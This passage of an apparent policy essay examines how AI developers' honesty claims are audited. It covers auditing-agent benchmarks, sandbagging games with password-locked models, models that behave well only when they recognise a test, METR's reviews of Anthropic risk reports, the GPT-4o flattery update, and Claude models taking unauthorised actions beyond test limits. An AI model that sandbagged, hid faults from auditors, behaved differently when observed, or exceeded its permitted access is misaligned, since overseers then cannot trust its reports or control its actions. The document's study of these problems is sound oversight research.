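| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with their opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

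The three best tools don't involve looking inside the model. Each uses a second AI model to write a large and varied set of prompts. When the auditing agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than simply chatting with the model. An outside auditor would still need the developer's cooperation, because an ordinary chat window doesn't offer these techniques.

Tools that used the models' internals had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did between three and four percentage points worse than chat alone. The change meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

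Success also varied by fault. The agent reliably identified flattery through chat because it appears in ordinary answers. It found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 when it had results from the automated audit, which holds longer conversations. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat. However, when the model wrote messages in the role of the user, the model tended to invent Anthropic employees. With that clue, the agent found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. An auditor whom the model treats like any other customer could easily miss this kind of fault.

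The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. Its average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wanted to hide a fault could therefore defeat most of these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained in each fault separately, which may leave clearer traces, so accidental faults might be even harder to find. Stronger auditing agents than Haiku 4.5 may do better.

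Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault and the agent knew it, so the results can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had no fault. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding what a model can do. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

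The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and examining their internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half.

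After training on a single correct answer from a test, the sandbagging models performed at full strength on that test. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the auditors still couldn't tell the two kinds apart. An auditor who suspects a model of falsely saying "I don't know" could try the same method, though a better score afterwards would not prove that the model had been hiding anything.

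With so few models and one team of auditors, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a reliable error rate. Their game also resembles an audit of a malicious developer. By contrast, if a model learned to sandbag by accident, its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

### When the model recognises the audit

A model can often tell a test from ordinary use, perhaps because the company in the story is fictional or the dilemma is too neat. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then

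detected fault rate = true fault rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misleads users in 10% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 20% of test conversations as tests and behaves honestly in those. An audit will detect deception in 8% of its tests. If the next version recognises 80% of the tests, the detected rate will fall to 2%, and the developer can report that deception has dropped by three-quarters, although users are misled as often as before. Removing the filters and instructions won't expose the problem, because the model itself recognises the tests. Neither will new questions that still look like test questions.

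In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Their main disagreement was over Anthropic's tests. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened them, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour they had missed. It was partly reassured because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is much less useful as evidence that a model doesn't flatter people, because they are less likely to notice flattery than a catastrophe.

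Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic recreated a scenario in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked outside computer systems. Newer Claude models took harmful actions in it only after stating that it was a simulation, and they might have held back if they had thought it was real. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so an auditor can't rely on what a model says about its own conduct either.

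### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are the most detailed public record of an outsider checking a frontier developer's claims. They concern catastrophic harm rather than everyday honesty, but Anthropic's argument depends partly on whether its models could deceive the people who monitor them.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample test data for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Key employees gave interviews, and METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic removed small amounts of technical detail from the public version, and METR judged these redactions justified.

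METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might be pursuing bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could read. METR thought this unlikely, but Anthropic's tests might have missed it.

Later reviews were more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

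Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's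 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

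Anthropic has since widened METR's access. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), reports that in October six METR staff began getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Giving an auditor more access has not meant that the public sees more evidence. METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and freely published its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see where the important redactions are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what was removed. Honesty audits could have a similar problem, since training records are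 the best evidence of whether a fix is real and developers have strong reasons to keep them secret.

Nearly all of this record concerns one auditor and one developer. METR has also tried a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape control.

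### What audits have changed

An audit can find a fault, correct what the developer says about it, or lead the developer to train its models differently. Only the last makes a model more honest, and it is the effect of audits with the least evidence.

Outsiders have found faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

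Even preparing for an audit can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. In August, before METR had begun its investigation, staff assembling complete records for METR found a set that their earlier scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

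There is stronger evidence that audits correct developers' claims. While METR was reviewing the 2025 report, its count of significant issues fell from six to three and its count of minor ones from 17 to nine. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the totals don't show exactly how many Anthropic resolved, but METR confirms that the published report dealt with many of them.

A correction in 2026 concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put the speedup below a factor of two in its public August report but conceded in the private version that it might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published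 on November 5, also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The filing doesn't credit METR, so METR's influence is possible but unproven.

Anthropic corrected another claim without METR's involvement. In July it had described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. An outside auditor who had read only the July account would have looked for a fault in the test set-up and might have missed the models' bias.

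There is little evidence that audits change training. METR's 2025 recommendations included filtering training data, but developers can easily ignore a recommendation. The clearest change followed the 2026 incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour, renewed its efforts to repair or remove training exercises that reward misconduct, and continued to expand its alignment training.

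The British institute's findings probably contributed to those changes, but Anthropic had found most of the incidents itself, and real harm to outsiders would have pushed it to act anyway. In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects updated training exercises explain some of the improvement, but it designed and ran the comparison itself. To show that an audit had led to a real fix, an outsider would have to test the models before and after the change with questions Anthropic had never seen.

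## Who pays and appoints the auditor, and how does that change the findings?

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer it checks risks losing a client if it reports a fault. In a field experiment with polluting factories in India, this arrangement produced many false reports. Changing the arrangement made the auditors more truthful and led the dirtiest factories to pollute less. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI audits. Six leading American AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and each will hire its own.

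### Why an auditor may go easy on a client

A developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different firm next time, and other developers may learn which auditors are lenient. An auditor can keep a client without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, testing only the version of the model that the developer suggests, or describing a serious fault as minor.

A lenient auditor can change what a developer builds. In the earlier example, the audit found faults in 8% of answers after the surface mitigation and 2% after the fix. At $2 million per percentage point, the fix saved $12 million, more than its extra cost of $9 million. If a lenient auditor reports 3% instead of 8%, the fix saves only $2 million, so the developer chooses the surface mitigation. This can happen even if the auditor had full access to the model and ran excellent tests.

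Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays the rater affects the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

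An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's fee, but it still needs access. The developer can refuse access or keep a veto over publication, as happened with METR's October review.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

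But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and they paid too little for honest work. An audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they hadn't taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants in and around two cities. They randomly put about half the plants under the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

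- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
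- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

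| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors seem to have picked plausible figures below the limit.

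The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% without replacing the auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system.

Actual pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system inflated the average effect,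 which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board set penalties. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, in more than 70% of cases it issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's utilities cut off, compared with less than 10% of cases for plants less than 50% over the limit. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from an accurate audit than the others did.

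Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the study had no randomly chosen comparison group without them. The researchers roughly estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the effect might shrink after two years if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

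Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors at random, and plants now pay a fixed price for the audit, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. 3ie, which funded the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board still had not introduced on-site re-checks four years later, and that two other states had consulted on similar reforms but changed nothing.

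The missing re-checks matter because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still invent readings or secretly take money from a plant for a favourable report.

### What would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Each large developer could pay a fixed levy into a fund, and the fund could pay the auditors regardless of their findings. A moderately thorough audit costing $1 million would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer bringing in $500 million.

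Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of plants. There are few frontier developers and few organisations that can audit them, and an auditor may need months to understand how a company trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An outside body could, for instance, appoint an auditor for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it.

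Re-checks worked in Gujarat because pollution is a physical quantity. A second inspector could return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. Honesty has no equivalent instrument, so the value of a re-check depends on the fault:

- For hallucination, a second team can put secret questions to a saved copy of the model and mark the answers against a key. This is in one way easier than checking pollution, because a saved model doesn't change between visits.
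- For sycophancy, two careful auditors can reach different results by using different measures. A bonus for matching the re-check would reward them for choosing the same measure, even a poor one.
- For deception, the auditor has to establish what the model had reason to believe, and a second auditor faces the same difficulty.

An overseer can also test auditors when the correct findings are unknown. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an overseer could train faults into some models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and mix them with models that have no planted fault. Auditors would lose pay for missing a fault or inventing one. This would expose auditors who never find anything, although skill at finding planted faults may not carry over to accidental ones.

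The Gujarat board could also close a plant, which gave owners a reason to care about accurate audits. More truthful AI audits may change little if developers face no consequences for bad results.

### New York's audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a requirement to hire an auditor can fail when companies have too much discretion. The law, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). The employer hires an independent auditor and publishes a summary of the results.

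The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and racial groups. Its main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires nothing of an employer whose audit reveals a disparity.

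For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that should tell applicants about the hiring tool. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if it has enough influence over the hiring decision, for example by outweighing every other criterion. Two employers with identical software can therefore disagree about whether the law covers them, and an outsider can't tell which is right.

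Employers also have a financial reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one that continues all year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* had ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that fair, but employers with worse figures may also have chosen not to publish them.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 guideline could often have failed it once the researchers accounted for the missing data. The city's rules contribute to such gaps. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, they let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what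 evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants to please a client can make all these choices in the client's favour.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York state comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. New York City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

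This evidence comes from companies that use AI tools, and it concerns bias rather than honesty. It doesn't show that auditors falsified results for the employers who paid them. But it suggests that an honesty law should define its scope by something outsiders can check, such as revenue or number of users. If the law covered only models that "substantially influence" what people believe, a developer could decide that its own chatbot was exempt.

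### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive the reports and ensure that the company deals with any problems.

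The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White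 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract for a very narrow audit on December 31. It would face no penalty if it signed nothing.

The Accord may also do little for everyday honesty. The risks it names include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. A model that deceives its developer would probably count as an alignment problem, but an auditor could follow the Accord without checking whether a chatbot invents court cases or praises bad business plans.

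Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then report favourably on them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules. But the Accord does lack these definitions, and the December commitments didn't supply them.

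Duball quotes a broader criticism from Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the Accord as "a start".

A federal law could set firmer rules for auditors, but Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would override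 some state laws, saying the wording was "not precise enough".

It may be too early to require auditors to be licensed, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and a slow licensing process could exclude some of the best. But without a licence to lose, a lenient auditor risks only its reputation, and some clients may prefer an auditor known to be lenient. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since evaluators would be examining its models.

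### When employees talk to the auditor

Even an independent auditor depends on employees to explain what the records leave out, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can become. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

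OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

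These accounts don't make clear what the researchers shared or whether the policies allowed it. A developer has legitimate secrets, such as unreleased research and customers' data, so some rules on sharing them are reasonable. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less. The evaluator may then miss a fault that someone at the company knows about.

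Whistleblower laws offer only limited help. California's SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

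That list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. Flattery or ordinary hallucination also wouldn't usually count as a catastrophic risk. An older California law covers more subjects. It protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, which could include false advertising about a model's honesty, to a government agency or a manager, but it doesn't list private auditors either.

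A contract could close part of this gap by letting staff give the auditor any relevant information and by stating which secrets need special handling. US law gives financial auditors a related protection by forbidding directors and officers of listed companies from coercing or misleading them. The Accord's four layers include no similar protection.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it doesn't solve | Evidence |
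|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay no longer depends on pleasing the client | The developer may still choose a friendly auditor | Part of the Gujarat package; not tested alone |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | Few auditors are qualified, and developers may lobby whoever assigns them | Part of the Gujarat package; not tested alone |
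| Accreditation | Unqualified firms can't do the work | Accredited auditors still want repeat business | Gujarat's auditors had certificates when they filed false reports |
| An overseer of auditors | Somebody re-checks the work and can punish bad audits | The client may still choose and pay the auditor | Re-checks were part of the Gujarat package; the US has overseen financial auditors this way since 2002 |

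Accreditation looks weakest on its own. The United States went further after a series of accounting scandals. In 2002, as Duflo and colleagues describe, Congress created a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

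The Gujarat results support combining the remedies for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign auditors for several years at a time, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Audits for hallucination are the best place to start because they are the easiest to re-check. The outside body would need to be independent of the developers. If they appointed its directors and set its budget, they would still influence the auditors indirectly.

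The six companies could create such a fund without waiting for Congress, since they have already agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Their December commitments instead leave each company to hire its own auditor.

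## Does bad publicity make developers fix their models?

Bad publicity can make a developer act within days, but the developer often adds an instruction or a restriction instead of improving the model. The best evidence that publicity can lead to real improvement comes from face-analysis software. Three companies sharply cut their error rates after researchers published them, though mainly on the task the researchers had tested.

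### When a bad reputation costs a company money

Publicity can't hurt a developer much unless people can see the fault. An invented court case becomes obvious once a judge looks it up, but a chatbot that slightly overpraises thousands of business plans gives journalists much less to report, especially since many users like flattery.

People also need to know which developer is at fault. If a bank's chatbot misinforms customers about fees, they will blame the bank, and few will learn who trained the model.

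Finally, customers need a better alternative. If every chatbot invents citations equally often, a lawyer gains nothing by switching. Publishing error rates for several named chatbots shows the lawyer which one makes the fewest errors and gives the developers of the worst ones a reason to catch up. Model leaderboards already publish such comparisons for short factual questions.

In the decision rule given earlier, publicity raises the penalty P. But news coverage fades, so a developer that expects only a few weeks of bad press may settle for a quick patch.

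### Face-analysis companies before and after an audit

In May 2017, researchers ran an audit called Gender Shades on commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. The products guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The test photographs included similar numbers of men and women, and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

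The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 without naming any company in the paper. They published the names in February 2018, and *The New York Times* covered the story. They deliberately named several rivals at once, because a company that sees a competitor improve has more reason to improve too.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

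| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

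All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the audit, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points depending on the company. For lighter-skinned men, whose error rate was already close to zero, the drop was at most 0.3 points. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively, while neither made any mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

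The comparison can't prove that the publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The companies also weren't chosen at random. The second audit included Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first audit. With only five companies, other differences between them could explain much of the result.

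Still, the audit probably contributed. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions. For most outside pressures on AI developers, the evidence of influence is less direct.

IBM's own figures show why someone other than the developer should do the retest. The company ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Leaving out the hard cases improved the published figure, as the filter did in the earlier medical chatbot example.

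### OpenAI's flattering update

The clearest case involving honesty began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes intended to improve the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

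In OpenAI's checks before the release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but hands-on testing did not explicitly look for it and the release checks included no specific test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

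OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| OpenAI's response | When | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Night of April 27 | Surface mitigation |
| Return to the previous GPT-4o | From April 28 | Removed the added sycophancy from the model, but not what the older version already had |
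| Adjustments to training to reduce sycophancy | Planned that week | Underlying fix, if it works |
| Sycophancy tests before each release | Under way by May 2 | Neither; helps OpenAI find the fault |
| Blocking a release over problems such as deception or hallucination | Promised on May 2 | Neither; gives OpenAI a reason to fix a fault before release |

OpenAI described the planned training changes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published earlier that week. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed the fuller account and compared it to the report an engineering team writes after a service failure.

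Publicity could work easily in this case because everybody knew which company was responsible, and users could compare the new model with the one they had used a week earlier. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month, far fewer people would have noticed. The fix was also easy, because OpenAI could restore the previous model instead of inventing a new training method.

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of public criticism from that of the company's own monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to publicity. OpenAI might have withdrawn the update anyway. The new tests are better evidence that publicity mattered, because OpenAI had known about the risk before the update but started adding a test for it to its release checks only after the failure became public.

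Later measurements suggest the models improved somewhat. OpenAI reported a lower sycophancy rate for GPT-5 that August, which is consistent with a change in training, but an outsider would have to run the same test on GPT-4o and its successors to confirm it. Noshin and colleagues collected Reddit posts from the second half of 2025 in which ChatGPT users were still complaining about flattery. Those posts show that flattery hadn't disappeared, but not whether it had become rarer.

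### Chatbots' answers about voting

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good published error rates for seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them in the same words. By the time of publication, they had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races.

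In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. For 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate varied greatly by product:

- Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three.
- Copilot did so in one in four.
- ChatGPT did so in one in ten.

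Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the sample. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The test also counted failures to answer, which error rates alone would miss. When researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

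NPR reported the findings nationally on November 2, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story and the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to how Copilot answers election questions.

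Anthropic's objection matters for voters, most of whom use the ordinary website, but a test without the safeguards reveals more about the model itself. Microsoft's reply is impossible to assess without knowing what it changed and how often Copilot was wrong afterwards.

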